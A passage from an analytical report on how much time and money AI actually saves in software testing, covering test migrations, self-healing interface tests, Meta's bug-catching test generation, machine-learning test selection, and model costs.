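The estimate of 1.5 years may be too low or too high. It equals about 55 minutes per file, which seems modest for understanding the component and the purpose of the test, then rewriting the whole file. Covey-Brandt describes these files as the last and hardest. Since they blocked a major update to another library, Airbnb would probably have had to convert them eventually. This makes the saving more convincing than Uber's saved hours on tests that engineers might never have written.

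By the time of the slides, Airbnb had completed 12 more migrations with the same method, covering a million lines of code, and estimated that this had saved more than seven developer years. That averages about seven months per migration, less than half the saving on the Enzyme tests. In the slides, Airbnb does not say how many of the 12 involved tests. The total also depends on 12 more estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand, and Airbnb might have postponed some of the migrations indefinitely without AI.

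### The same conversion at Slack and Asana

Other companies have also converted their Enzyme tests, so their estimates can be compared. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* dates from 2024, when the company was using the older model Claude 2.1. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes a conversion finished that year with OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

| Company | Enzyme tests to convert | Estimate for doing it by hand | Implied time per file | Result with AI |
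|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | 3,400 files | 1.5 developer years | 55 minutes | Six developer weeks |
| Slack | 15,000 test cases | Over 10,000 hours | About 4.5 hours | 22 percent of developer time saved |
| Asana | Over 3,000 files | About $6 million | Up to 14 hours | 1.5 weeks of engineering time and $12,000 |

The implied times are converted from the companies' own figures. The conversions assume that Slack's files contain about seven test cases each, as in the sample the company analysed, and that an engineer at Asana costs $300,000 a year. The files at the three companies surely differed in difficulty, but hardly by a factor of 15, so the estimates depend as much on how each company made them as on the work involved.

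The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, asked Asana how it had calculated its figure. Asana had multiplied a generous estimate of the time needed to convert one file by the number of files, then added the time needed to remove the old framework. The newsletter considers the result too high, partly because engineers get faster with practice. In another version of its post, Asana bases the estimate on a team of three engineers working for five years.

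The five-year figure is also misleading. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) presents it as the amount of work Codex did in two weeks. But an Asana manager told The Pragmatic Engineer that five years was how long the company expected to take to finish a low-priority project that people worked on when they had time. Asana also improved test coverage and cleaned up old test code during the project, and its $6 million figure includes that extra work.

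The saving was still large. At Airbnb's much lower rate of 55 minutes per file, 3,000 files would have taken about 69 weeks, or 46 times as long as the 1.5 weeks Asana spent. The engineers gave Codex a five-sentence instruction, ran up to four agents at a time on different folders and checked on them twice a day. More elaborate setups mostly made the results worse. Asana credits its clean code base with many good examples to copy, a clear definition of done (no more Enzyme) and fast automatic checks. Its engineers had to step in mostly because their own checking tools were slow and unreliable. OpenAI adds that an engineer reviewed every change, which would again leave little more than a minute per file over 1.5 weeks.

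Slack's figure of 22 percent shows how much the models have improved, though it isn't a measurement of time either. The company first wrote conversion rules that didn't use AI, and these converted 45 percent of the code in its evaluation files. Claude alone converted 40 to 60 percent, with inconsistent results. Combining the two and showing Claude the page that each test produced raised this to 80 percent in nine files that engineers checked by hand. Of a larger sample of about 2,300 test cases, only about 500, or 22 percent, passed after conversion.

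Slack treats those 500, or 22 percent, as the share of time saved. This assumes that a passing test saves all of the manual work and a failing one saves none. But people still reviewed the passing tests, which were probably among the easier ones, and a nearly correct draft can save time even if it fails. Slack says that some properly converted tests did not count because of errors elsewhere in the file.

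### Conversions that took months

Salesforce used its own AI product, Agentforce, to move 57,000 unit tests from an old framework, xUnit, to Jest in nine months. *Need for AI Speed* (Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari) estimates that the work would have taken six years manually and concludes that AI made it eight times faster. The difference between calendar time and labour matters even more here than at Airbnb. If the six years are one person's labour and three people worked on the project throughout, AI cut the labour by a factor of less than three.

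The team checked its work more thoroughly, however. It kept every original test and ran the old and new versions side by side for two months on real changes, which caught some errors that reviewers had missed. About 5 percent of the tests, or nearly 3,000, needed manual work. Running both versions guards well against converted tests that fail when they shouldn't, but it catches a weakened test only if a developer introduces a relevant bug during those two months.

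Comparing AI with manual work can also credit AI with savings that ordinary software could deliver. In four months, Uber moved more than 75,000 test classes from version 4 to version 5 of JUnit, a Java test framework. Mishra and Vejju (2026), in *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale*, say the company did this with OpenRewrite, which changes code according to fixed rules. An attempt to use generative AI on several files at once was "unsuccessful", and engineers used AI only to help find the causes of failures. The Pragmatic Engineer nevertheless lists the project as a migration by two engineers and AI.

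Fixed rules work well when most old commands have a clear replacement, and they need less review because they give the same result every time. The Enzyme conversions needed LLMs because the two libraries test in different ways. A company planning a conversion should first find out how much of the work fixed rules can do, and count only the rest as a possible saving from AI.

### Self-healing interface tests

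A framework conversion happens once, but interface tests need repairs whenever the screen changes. Many vendors sell "self-healing" tests to handle these repairs. Garousi, Joy and colleagues found the feature in 32 of the 56 tools they reviewed in *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024).

A test script finds a button by a property such as its internal ID, which testers call a locator. A self-healing tool also records other properties, such as the button's text, its position on the page and the elements around it. When the locator stops working, the tool uses these to search for the most likely match, presses that button and lets the test continue. Parasoft Selenic, one of the tools the researchers tried, gives each possible new locator a confidence score based on how well the property identifies the button and how stable it has been in earlier runs. After the test, it lists the repairs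 so a tester can accept them.

Garousi and colleagues tested Selenic on two small open-source web applications, for which they wrote 33 interface tests. They changed properties of the pages by hand to break the locators. The tool repaired the locators after all five changes in an application for veterinary clinics, but after only one of three in a blogging application. In one case, it found no replacement locator after the researchers turned an input field into a button. In others, it repaired a locator in some tests but missed the same one elsewhere.

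The researchers conclude that the tool makes maintenance more efficient, but they did not time repairs with or without it. Eight changes in two small applications are far too few to give a reliable success rate. Studies from companies could fill the gap, but *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) found that researchers still mostly design new tools and evaluate them "in the lab".

The older Saab study offers a rough limit on what such tools could save. It measured the time spent replacing the pictures that scripts used to find buttons, which is similar to repairing locators, separately from the time spent changing the steps of the tests. Replacing pictures took about 42 percent of the time in the large update and about 72 percent in the small one. A self-healing tool can help with that part, but if the checkout gains a new page, somebody still has to rewrite the steps.

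If a tool repaired three quarters of the broken locators, as Selenic did in the small trial, it would have saved roughly 30 to 55 percent of Saab's maintenance time, before subtracting review time. ACCELQ's promise of 30 to 40 percent shorter maintenance cycles is therefore plausible as a gross saving, though neither the company nor the trial provides evidence for it. A team that updates its tests often would save closer to 55 percent, but it would have much less maintenance work to begin with.

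*AI in GUI-based testing* (Amalfitano, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of AI in interface testing, offers little evidence on converting or maintaining existing tests. It surveyed 107 people from universities and companies, following interviews with 45 practitioners. Respondents used AI mainly to define test cases, but also to design oracles, for instance by comparing images, and to optimise collections of tests. The survey covered perceived benefits and limitations, but it was built around these three activities, so the repair of old tests was not a main subject.

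Unlike converting a test, repairing a locator can hide a real defect, because the product has changed and the old test may be failing for a good reason. Suppose a test enters an expired discount code in the web shop, presses "Apply" and expects the total to stay at €60. A developer then removes the "Apply" button by mistake. The tool substitutes the closest match, the nearby "Redeem" button for gift cards. The total stays at €60, so the test passes even though customers can no longer use discount codes.

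Garousi and colleagues warn that a repaired test can keep passing while it presses the wrong element. They also quote user reviews of several tools, including complaints that Mabl, a commercial testing tool, sometimes applied repairs without explaining them. *The Future of Software Testing* (2024) adds that when a step in a process has changed its meaning, a repair that preserves the old behaviour can hide a real fault, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

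Testers can limit the danger by checking each repair before accepting it. They then save the time it takes to find a new locator but still have to look at the page and decide whether the change was intentional. A tool that applies repairs automatically saves that time too, but the team may not learn about a missing button until a customer complains.

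## Catching bugs in new code and choosing which tests to run

AI tools can help check whether a code change breaks anything before it reaches customers. Some write new tests that should fail if the change contains a bug. Others pick, from thousands of existing tests, the ones most likely to fail. Picking tests has cut machine use and waiting by amounts that companies can measure. The time saved by catching bugs is much harder to measure because it comes mostly from preventing failures.

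### Tests written to fail

Most test generators, including TestGen-LLM and AutoCover, keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they can't catch bugs already in new code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from Meta, calls this limit the "Regression Only Trap". It calls the tests that are kept "hardening" tests, because they protect current behaviour against later changes.

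A catching test is meant to fail. The tool writes it while a change is under review and runs it on the old and new versions of the program. Suppose a developer tidies up the web shop's price function and types `>` instead of `>=`. A test that expects €45 for a €50 order passes on the old version and fails on the new one, which exposes the mistake. When a catching test fails, the developer fixes the bug or, if the new behaviour is correct, throws the test away.

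The old version's behaviour is the standard for correctness here, which works well as long as nobody meant to change it. If marketing had asked for a minimum order of €60, the same test would fail even though the change was correct. The tool therefore needs information about what the developer intended.

### How Meta looks for bugs in a change

Meta has run such a tool on its server software since September 2025, as Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. The tool generates many tests for each bug it finds, so Meta runs it overnight on spare computers, and only on changes that a separate model flags as risky.

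An LLM first infers the purpose of a change from the changed code, its title and its summary. It then lists what could go wrong in carrying out that purpose. For the tidied-up price function, the list might include a shifted price limit or a discount code that works twice. For each risk, the LLM inserts a matching bug into a copy of the old program and writes a test that passes on the old program but fails on the copy. The tool then runs these tests on the developer's actual change, and any test that fails becomes a candidate.

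Meta compared this method with several simpler ones. In one, the LLM treats the change itself as the inserted bug and doesn't try to infer the change's purpose. The others reuse tools that write hardening tests.

| Method | Tests generated | Passed on the old code, failed on the new | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of writing hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
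| TestGen-LLM, only tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% |
| Hardening tests aimed at inserted bugs | 754 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Treating the change as a bug | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Inferring purpose and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
| All methods | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% |

Becker and colleagues describe the gain from looking at the change as fourfold. The last two methods together produced candidates at a rate of 3.8 percent, about four times the rate of hardening tests that had to add coverage or detect an inserted bug. The gain is only about twofold compared with TestGen-LLM without the coverage requirement. Inferring the purpose clearly worked best, but it found a candidate for only 7.9 percent of the changes for which it wrote tests.

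Most candidates are false alarms, so Meta filters them. Fixed rules search the logs and the test code for signs of a bad test, such as a crashed test server or a check that depends on the order of items in a list. Other rules raise a candidate's score, such as when a value changes from true to false although nobody edited the line that defines it. Several LLMs also judge whether the failure looks unintended, and a person then decides which candidates to raise with the developer.

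The developer receives a short chat message instead of a test. In the web shop, the message might be "An order of exactly €50 used to get the discount and no longer does. Is that intended?" Meta's engineers could answer such questions much faster than they could read test code.

### Eight bugs from 41 messages

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, Meta contacted 41 engineers this way. Eight confirmed a bug, though one passage of the paper gives the number as seven. Meta concluded that four of the bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Two others led to code that guards against similar errors, and developers abandoned the changes containing the remaining two.

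Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total, or about 20 minutes per real bug. This estimate leaves out the time people spent choosing which 41 messages to send.

That work was probably much larger. In October and November, two engineers, later four, reviewed 600 candidates by hand and checked each other's verdicts. Becker and colleagues found that the LLM judges could cut this review by about 70 percent by removing obvious false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes per candidate, reviewing all 600 takes 50 hours, and the filter would save 35 of those hours.

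But nobody had to review these candidates before Meta built the tool. The 70 percent cut applies to work that the generated tests created, and the remaining 15 hours in this example are extra work.

The figure also holds only if the filter does not throw away real bugs. Over 98 percent of the candidates that got the LLM judges' lowest scores were false alarms. But Becker and colleagues point out that almost all candidates were false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would have done about as well. They write only that they "believe" they lost no real catches.

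They also compared the filters' scores on changes that reviewers accepted with their scores on changes that reviewers sent back or developers dropped. Useful filters should find more suspicious failures in the second group. Five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in that direction for the simpler method, which treats the change as a bug, but only one did for the method that infers the change's purpose.

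The case for Meta's tool therefore rests on the four serious failures it prevented, which Meta does not convert into hours. That would require estimating how long each failure would have lasted, how many people would have worked on it and how much it would have harmed users. Those estimates would be even less certain than the ones for writing tests by hand. Four cases are also too few to predict how many failures the tool will prevent in a year.

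The search still produces tests when it finds no bug. Between 11 November and 11 December 2025, the two methods that take the code change into account generated 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed on the new code. Becker and colleagues suggest keeping the passing tests as regression tests, although engineers would first have to review them, as they do with other generated tests.

### How a model ranks existing tests

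Large companies have so many tests that they can't run them all on every change. *Practical Pipeline-Aware Regression Test Optimization for Continuous Integration* (Schwendner, Knoche and colleagues, 2025) reports that BMW's 6,500 developers in one large code base trigger about 28 million test executions a day. An automated test run takes 34 minutes on average before a change is merged into the main code and 56 minutes afterwards, even though BMW already skips tests that the change can't affect. Nearly all of these test executions pass, including over 97 percent of those in pre-merge runs that contained a failure.

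Test selection runs only some of the tests, while test prioritisation runs all of them, starting with those most likely to fail. Most companies do this with older and much cheaper machine-learning models rather than LLMs. These are often sets of decision trees, which the companies train on their own records.

Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*. For each test, a model receives data such as how often the test failed in the last week or month, how often developers have edited the changed files, and how close those files are to the test in the folder structure. The training data also includes whether the test failed. For a new change, the model scores every test, and the system sorts the tests by score and runs as many as the time budget allows. A change to the web shop's price function would move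 the discount tests to the top of the list and the password tests to the bottom.

Facebook, now Meta, has used machine learning to choose tests on a large scale. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the system ran fewer than a third of the tests that depended on the changed code and halved the machine cost of testing changes. The system still caught over 95 percent of individual test failures and over 99.9 percent of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to flag it.

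### Faster results or more failures caught

A more recent example comes from T-Technologies, a company with more than 40,000 code repositories. One of its mobile apps has about 6,600 interface tests, which take over three hours to run, so the company had been running the full set only at night. For individual changes, it used a tool that selected tests using coverage records. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) compares that tool with a machine-learning model, using monthly averages from live use.

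| Approach | Share of tests run | Share of failing tests caught | Time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 100% | 100% | 202 minutes |
| Earlier coverage-based tool | 43% | 21% | 19.5 minutes |
| Model, top 0.8% of tests | 0.8% | 26% | 6.9 minutes |
| Model, top 15% of tests | 15% | 95% | 36.2 minutes |

The headline result, catching 95 percent of failing tests 5.6 times faster, is measured against a full run of 202 minutes, which developers were not waiting for after every change. Compared with the tool they had, the 15 percent setting takes about 17 minutes longer and catches over four times as many failing tests, while the 0.8 percent setting saves nearly 13 minutes and catches only slightly more.

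Plyusnin and colleagues write that their deployment runs at most 50 tests per change, which is the 0.8 percent setting. About three quarters of failing tests then go unnoticed until the nightly run. The share of faulty changes missed is probably smaller, for the same reason as at Facebook, but the researchers don't report it.

The reported times also leave out compilation and repeated runs of failing tests. Early on, these made the new system slower than the old one, even though it ran fewer tests. The model was better at picking tests that would fail, and the system reran each failing test several times to rule out flakiness.

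### Seventy minutes earlier at Google

Google tests changes again after they are merged into the main code. It runs all affected tests in large batches, and a broken test typically takes one to two hours to show up. Google added faster runs in 2025, according to *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026). About every 20 minutes, it now runs a small set of tests that a model ranks as likely to be newly broken.

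Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, evaluated this approach on three months of production data. Running a quarter of the tests found 85 percent of the changes that broke something, and the median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37.

Choosing a quarter of the tests at random would have found 56 percent of those changes, so some of the 70 minutes must come from testing more often rather than from the model. The researchers compare detection times only with the old schedule and with a perfect model, so their results don't show how much.

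Detecting a bug 70 minutes earlier helps because the developer still remembers the change and fewer colleagues run into the broken code. It doesn't save 70 minutes of work, since the developer has usually moved on to something else. Kondareddy and colleagues treat detection time as a stand-in for productivity. They also expect diminishing returns. Cutting a delay from half a day to an hour may help noticeably, while cutting it from half an hour to ten minutes may not. Google still runs the full batches, so the evaluation shows a saving in waiting time but not in machine use.

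Google did save machine time with a simpler method that uses no AI. When it began to support a second type of processor, it left some combinations of test and processor until shortly before release instead of running every test on both types each time. Henderson and colleagues estimate that this saves about 25 percent of the machine cost of testing everything twice.

### What reordering the tests achieves

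Prioritisation shortens the wait only when a test fails, because a developer whose change is fine still waits for every test. Schwendner and colleagues replayed 20 weeks of BMW's logs, using only runs that contained a failure. With their model, the first failure appeared after 19 percent of the testing time on average, compared with 31 percent in random order. Even if testing filled an entire average run of 34 minutes, the developer would hear about the failure only about four minutes sooner.

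Once a change has joined BMW's main code, about 58 percent of test executions fail, many of them because the test has been broken for a long time. A model that predicts failures would mostly pick tests already known to be broken, so Schwendner and colleagues trained theirs to find tests whose result is about to change. They report that half the testing time was enough to detect 87 percent of the meaningful changes immediately and nearly all of them within five rounds. But elsewhere they give 81 percent for 60 percent of the testing time, so the 87 percent is probably too high or measures something slightly different.

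Simple rules can order tests nearly as well as a trained model. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization in the Real World*, by Son, An and colleagues, compared 37 ways of ordering the tests for SAP's database HANA, where testing before a merge often takes several hours. The score they used is close to 1 if all the failing tests come first and about 0.5 for a random order. The best model scored 0.815, and running the longest tests first scored 0.747.

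The score counts tests, not minutes, so it makes that rule look better than it is. A developer would have to wait for the longest tests to finish before getting any results. But another simple rule, which starts with the tests that cover most of the changed lines, beat the best model at moving the first failing test earlier. That may matter more than the overall order to a developer who only needs to know whether the change is broken.

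### When the skipped test would have failed

A model that selects tests will sometimes skip one that would have failed. To catch these failures, Facebook ran all its tests every few hours, and T-Technologies does so every night. BMW excludes its final check before a merge from the optimisation for the same reason. A skipped test therefore usually delays the discovery of a bug instead of letting the bug reach customers.

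The delay still creates extra work. Once the bug is in the main code, other developers' tests may fail for reasons unrelated to their own changes. Someone also has to find which change caused the failure, which is harder in a busy repository, and T-Technologies' largest ones receive up to 100 changes a day. None of these companies reports how many hours this takes, so the net time saved by test selection is unknown, even where the saving in machine time is well documented.

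The models are weakest on tests that have never failed. Jungwirth and colleagues studied BMW, the code-analysis product Teamscale and the development platform GitLab, and found that 39 percent of failing tests had no earlier failure on record. Some companies keep test results for only a week or two, which is too short to train a model. Flaky tests also distort the records. In JabRef, an open-source reference manager, over 90 percent of 1,065 test failures in 50 months were flaky.

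Jungwirth and colleagues instead trained a model on records of which tests developers had edited together with which code. Every company with a version history already has these records. In a replay of old data from the three projects, the model reached 0.86 to 0.91 on the same kind of score as in the SAP study, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for a model trained on past failures. The new model did better mainly on tests without earlier failures, so it suits companies that are just starting to collect test results.

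It did worse than chance on two BMW changes, because the failing test covered a large part of the program and had not been edited during the period studied. In the web shop, such a test could be a script that makes a complete purchase and has worked unchanged for years. A company can choose to always run tests like this, but that gives up some of the time saved.

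## Whether saved time becomes saved money

Most of the savings so far are in hours, and a company can save hours without spending less. Karhu and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2024 and found expected cost savings in four of them, but no actual cost savings. A company benefits financially only if some hours are left after prompting, checking and repair, and those hours lead it to spend less or earn more.

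### The net saving on a batch of tests

For a batch of generated tests, the calculation looks like this:

```
net saving = kept tests × time to write one by hand
           − candidates × (prompting + review)
           − kept tests × (repair + upkeep)
           − set-up
```

An engineer spends time prompting for and reviewing every candidate test, because she has to read a test before she can reject it, but she repairs and maintains only the tests she keeps.

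Suppose an engineer gets 100 candidate tests and keeps 44, matching the 44% of AutoCover's suggestions that Uber's engineers accept in the code editor. In this example, which uses invented times, writing a test by hand would take her 30 minutes. She spends 6 minutes on each candidate, 5 minutes repairing each test she keeps and 4 minutes on its later upkeep.

| Item | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
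| Gross saving | 44 × 30 minutes | +22.0 |
| Prompting and review | 100 × 6 minutes | −10.0 |
| Repair | 44 × 5 minutes | −3.7 |
| Upkeep | 44 × 4 minutes | −2.9 |
| Net saving before set-up | | +5.4 |

About a quarter of the gross saving is left, and small changes would eliminate it. She would gain nothing if each candidate took her a little over nine minutes instead of six, if she kept only 29 of the 100, or if she could write a test by hand in under 23 minutes.

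The calculation also assumes that she would have written all 44 tests herself. If she would never have written half of them, the gross saving falls to 11 hours and she loses 5.6 hours overall. This may still be worthwhile, because the company gets 22 tests it would otherwise lack, for about 15 minutes each, half the time they would take to write by hand.

The example probably overstates the upkeep that generated tests add, since hand-written tests need upkeep too. If both kinds need the same amount, upkeep cancels out for every generated test that replaces a hand-written one. The gain in the example then rises to 8.3 hours, and the loss in the second version shrinks to 4.1 hours. But generated tests may well need more upkeep, perhaps because they are longer or tied to details of the code. According to *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of tests that coding agents wrote for open-source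 projects, nobody yet knows how much maintenance such tests need in the long run.

A pipeline can take much longer to set up than a chat assistant. Magnus (2025) cites a figure of two months for building and deploying Volvo Trucks' tool for testing truck APIs in *Modeling The Impact Of AI On Software Development*, a master's thesis on two AI testing tools at the company. If one engineer had worked on such a tool for two months, or about 320 hours, a team that gains 5.4 hours per 100 candidates would need nearly 6,000 candidates to recover that time. If engineers kept 85 of every 100 candidates, as they did with NL2Test, the team would gain almost 20 hours per 100 and need only about 1,600.

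Volvo's tool may have paid off much sooner, since it took over the work of two to three full-time engineers. Even if two developers spent the full two months on it, the company would have recovered their time within another two months, not counting maintenance.

### From one task to a whole week

Suppose a tester spends eight hours of a 40-hour week, or 20 percent, writing tests. A tool that makes her twice as fast at this saves four hours, or 10 percent of the week. A test-writing tool can save at most 20 percent, and only if it writes perfect tests instantly. With the net gain from the example, about a quarter of the writing time, she saves two hours, or 5 percent.

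A company therefore needs to know where its testers' time goes before it buys an AI tool. Magnus asked testers and tool developers at Volvo to divide an imaginary $100 among the things that made testing slow. For vehicle control systems, the top item was the time spent writing test cases, which AI tools are meant to reduce. For APIs, it was dependence on particular people or on information from other teams. Writing test cases faster does little to reduce that dependence, although Volvo's tool also gathers and matches some of the information itself. Only three people ranked the items for control systems and four for APIs, so a few more answers could easily change the order.

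The same limit applies to software development as a whole. Bhati draws on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits, which are saved code changes, by 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. Bhati attributes this to review, integration, testing and deployment not speeding up as much as coding did. On this account, faster testing could be worth more than its share of the week suggests, but only if testing is the slowest remaining step.

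### How an hour turns into money

If a salaried tester finishes two hours early on Friday, the payroll stays the same. Bain (2025) reported that teams with AI assistants become 10 to 15 percent more productive, but that companies often don't use the saved time for more valuable work, so they see no positive return. Bain advises companies on such changes and has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the arithmetic is sound.

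The clearest way to turn saved hours into money is to buy less labour. A team that saves 16 hours a week, about three batches like the one in the example, can end the contract of a tester it hires for two days a week. If the 16 hours are spread across 48 people at 20 minutes each, there is no contract to end. The company may still benefit, for example from more careful testing of the checkout, but that gain won't appear in the accounts as a saving.

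Faster testing brings in money through an earlier release only if testing was holding the release up. If the web shop can launch its discount code two days sooner because the tests are ready, it earns two extra days of sales from the campaign, unless the launch has to wait for the legal department anyway.

Preventing failures can be worth far more than saving labour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop loses €2,000 in sales for every hour its checkout is down. One test that prevents a four-hour outage is then worth €8,000, far more than the value of the 5.4 hours in the example. Prevented failures are hard to value, however, because they leave no record. Meta concluded that its catching tests had prevented four serious failures, but it did not estimate how much money this saved.

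Machine time is easier to count, because a company that runs fewer tests uses fewer servers. Facebook's test selection tool halved the machine cost of testing, so it is better evidence of money saved than most of the hours in the earlier sections, although it used an older kind of machine learning, not an LLM.

### What the models cost to run

LLM providers usually charge by the token, and charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). You et al. report that NL2Test used an average of 35,400 input tokens and 7,200 output tokens per test. The company ran the model on its own private cloud, and the researchers give no price for this. At $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the rates in *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026), a test would cost about 28 cents. The cheapest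 of the 51 benchmark scenarios would cost about 13 cents, and the most expensive, with 157 recorded requests, about 67 cents. If a tester costs $60 an hour, 28 cents is the cost of about 17 seconds of work.

Retries drive up the price of generating tests. In the study of NLP libraries (collections of code for processing human language), generating tests for one class in a single pass cost about 7 cents. Letting the model repair its own tests raised this to 72 cents, and the repair rounds used about 81 percent of the tokens. *MR-Coupler* (2026), a tool that checks whether the results of related calls fit together, cost between 9 and 40 cents per method at August 2025 prices, depending on the model. These sums are small, but they can add up. At ten times the 28 cents estimated for NL2Test, the 100 candidates in the example would cost $280 and use up most of the engineer's gain, which is worth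 about $324 at $60 an hour.

Costs grow when a tool runs automatically for thousands of engineers. AutoCover starts in the background while people work in the code editor, and Rastenis and colleagues write that without limits the costs would be unpredictable and unsustainable. This is why it waits five minutes after the last save. Engineers often open files only to read them, and the number of changed lines proved an unreliable sign of real work.

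Uber also put the unchanging parts of its requests, such as the testing rules and language guidance, in blocks the provider can store and reuse at a lower price. Before the tool sends many requests in parallel, it sends one to fill this cache. The cache hit rate was 92 percent for the agent that checks tests in the editor and 54 percent for the agent that writes them, but only about 10 percent for the agent that plans them. Uber uses smaller models for simple style checks, limits retries per test and avoids doing the same work twice when two engineers need it at once. It can also change settings or switch features off remotely if costs rise faster than planned.

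Rastenis and colleagues publish token volumes but no dollar amounts. The test-writing agent used on the order of ten billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens without caching, that would cost about $50,000, which is not much for a company with thousands of engineers.

Coding agents are a larger expense. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already" (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams by how much they used them (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Asked what the company got in return, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the usage figures to more useful features for customers.

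Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, calculated that an engineer who reached the cap on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the $330,000 median pay for Uber's software engineers in the United States. She would have to save about the same share of her working time to cover that cost. If she spent a fifth of her week writing tests and the tools' only benefit were to double her speed at it, she would save 10 percent, just short of what she needed. Most engineers probably spend less than the cap, and the tools do much more than write tests, so this is a limiting case, not an estimate of Uber's return.

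Falling model costs may not save companies much money. Angelo cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running a highly advanced model will cost AI providers 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner expects companies' bills to fall less than that, because agents use far more tokens per task and providers will keep part of the saving. Individual testers can also get a misleading idea of the price from subsidised plans that large companies can no longer buy. Under such plans, Willison pays $100 a month to each of two providers for usage that would cost about $1,000 at the normal rate.

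### What checking costs

Bhati lists the costs of delivering a change written by an agent, including the model, the text it reads, the tools the agent calls, the computers it works on, automated test runs, human review, security checks, rework and failures after release. He proposes a "Verification Tax", which is the cost of test runs, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the change.

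In the invented example, generating 100 tests at 28 cents each costs $28. Reviewing them and repairing the 44 good ones takes 13.7 hours, or about $820 at $60 an hour, so review and repair cost about 29 times as much as generation. Switching to a model at half the price saves $14. A better model that cuts review from six minutes per test to five saves $100, so the company would come out ahead even if that model cost four times as much.

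Uber's DragonCrawl tool tests the company's mobile apps by using them as a customer would. According to *DragonCrawl* (2026), the first version used a small model on Uber's own machines that cost almost nothing to run. But engineers lost hours maintaining the reference datasets it needed, and it could not test complex flows. Uber moved to paid models from outside providers because the labour cost more than the tokens.

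Measurements of review time are rare. Bhati cites a figure from Google, where developers spend an average of about 60 minutes actively working on each of their code changes between sending it for review and merging it. The figure covers changes of all kinds. If a batch of ten generated tests needed the same attention, that would be six minutes per test, not counting the reviewer's time.

Companies can lower the Verification Tax by checking less, but Bhati warns that a low tax can also mean that people skip tests or approve changes without reading them. This may later lead to rework or to failures in front of customers.

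### Companies that have published sums

No company appears to have published a full account of what it actually spent on testing before and after adopting AI, including the cost of setting up the AI, running it and reviewing its output. A few have published partial accounts.

Uber first expected DragonCrawl to cost $1.8 million a year, assuming that the tool would run every test on every code change and send the model the full context with each request. Reusing earlier results cut the cost to $200,000. Uber estimates the saving at 27 developer years, worth about $8.9 million at the median pay that Willison uses. The models therefore cost about 2 percent of the claimed saving. Even if Uber's estimate of the time saved were ten times too high, the saving would be worth more than four times the cost of the models.

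That makes it very unlikely that the models cost more than they save. But the comparison includes only the cost of the models, not of the engineers who built the tool or who look into the failures it reports. The 27 developer years also don't mean that Uber employed 27 fewer people for a year. They are a kind of estimate that the company has since stopped reporting.

*AINTMA* (2026) describes a test-management tool that ranks tests by importance and suggests new ones. Twelve projects used it for 18 months. It cost $45,000 to set up and about $35,000 a year to run. The net savings of $680,000 came from saved engineering time, earlier revenue from faster releases, and fewer defects to fix after release.

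These are the right categories, but the totals do not fit together. Costs over 18 months come to $97,500, and $680,000 is about seven times that, a return of roughly 700 percent. The stated return is 340 percent. The project also reportedly broke even in about the ninth month, but evenly spread savings would have covered the set-up cost in about five weeks. Either nearly all the savings came late, or the calculation includes large costs that the summary leaves out. Counting earlier revenue is also risky. If a customer pays €10,000 in March instead of May, the company gains two months' use of the money, not €10,000.

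The tool's suggestions led people to write 1,247 new tests, and 312 of these, a quarter, caught defects that the existing tests had missed. Some engineers said it took significant effort to turn the suggestions into tests that ran. The tool therefore created work, but the defects it helped find made that work worthwhile.

One-off conversions are still the best case for money saved. Asana's cost about $21,000, including engineering time at $300,000 a year. Doing the same work by hand would have cost about $400,000 in pay, even at Airbnb's much lower estimate per file. Only a huge amount of uncounted review could close that gap. But Asana did not cut its payroll by $400,000. Its engineers had been doing the conversion when they had time, and the company gained their time for other projects.

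### Why there are so few accounts

Magnus set out to model the impact of AI at Volvo Trucks and considered methods based on cost, time and effort. He did not use them because of restrictions at the company and because the people he interviewed cared more about other things. Instead, he counted how many of the testers' complaints each tool addressed and how many of their good practices it preserved. The tool for control systems addressed all 20 complaints and preserved 16 of 17 good practices. The API tool addressed all 17 complaints and preserved 10 of 12 good practices.

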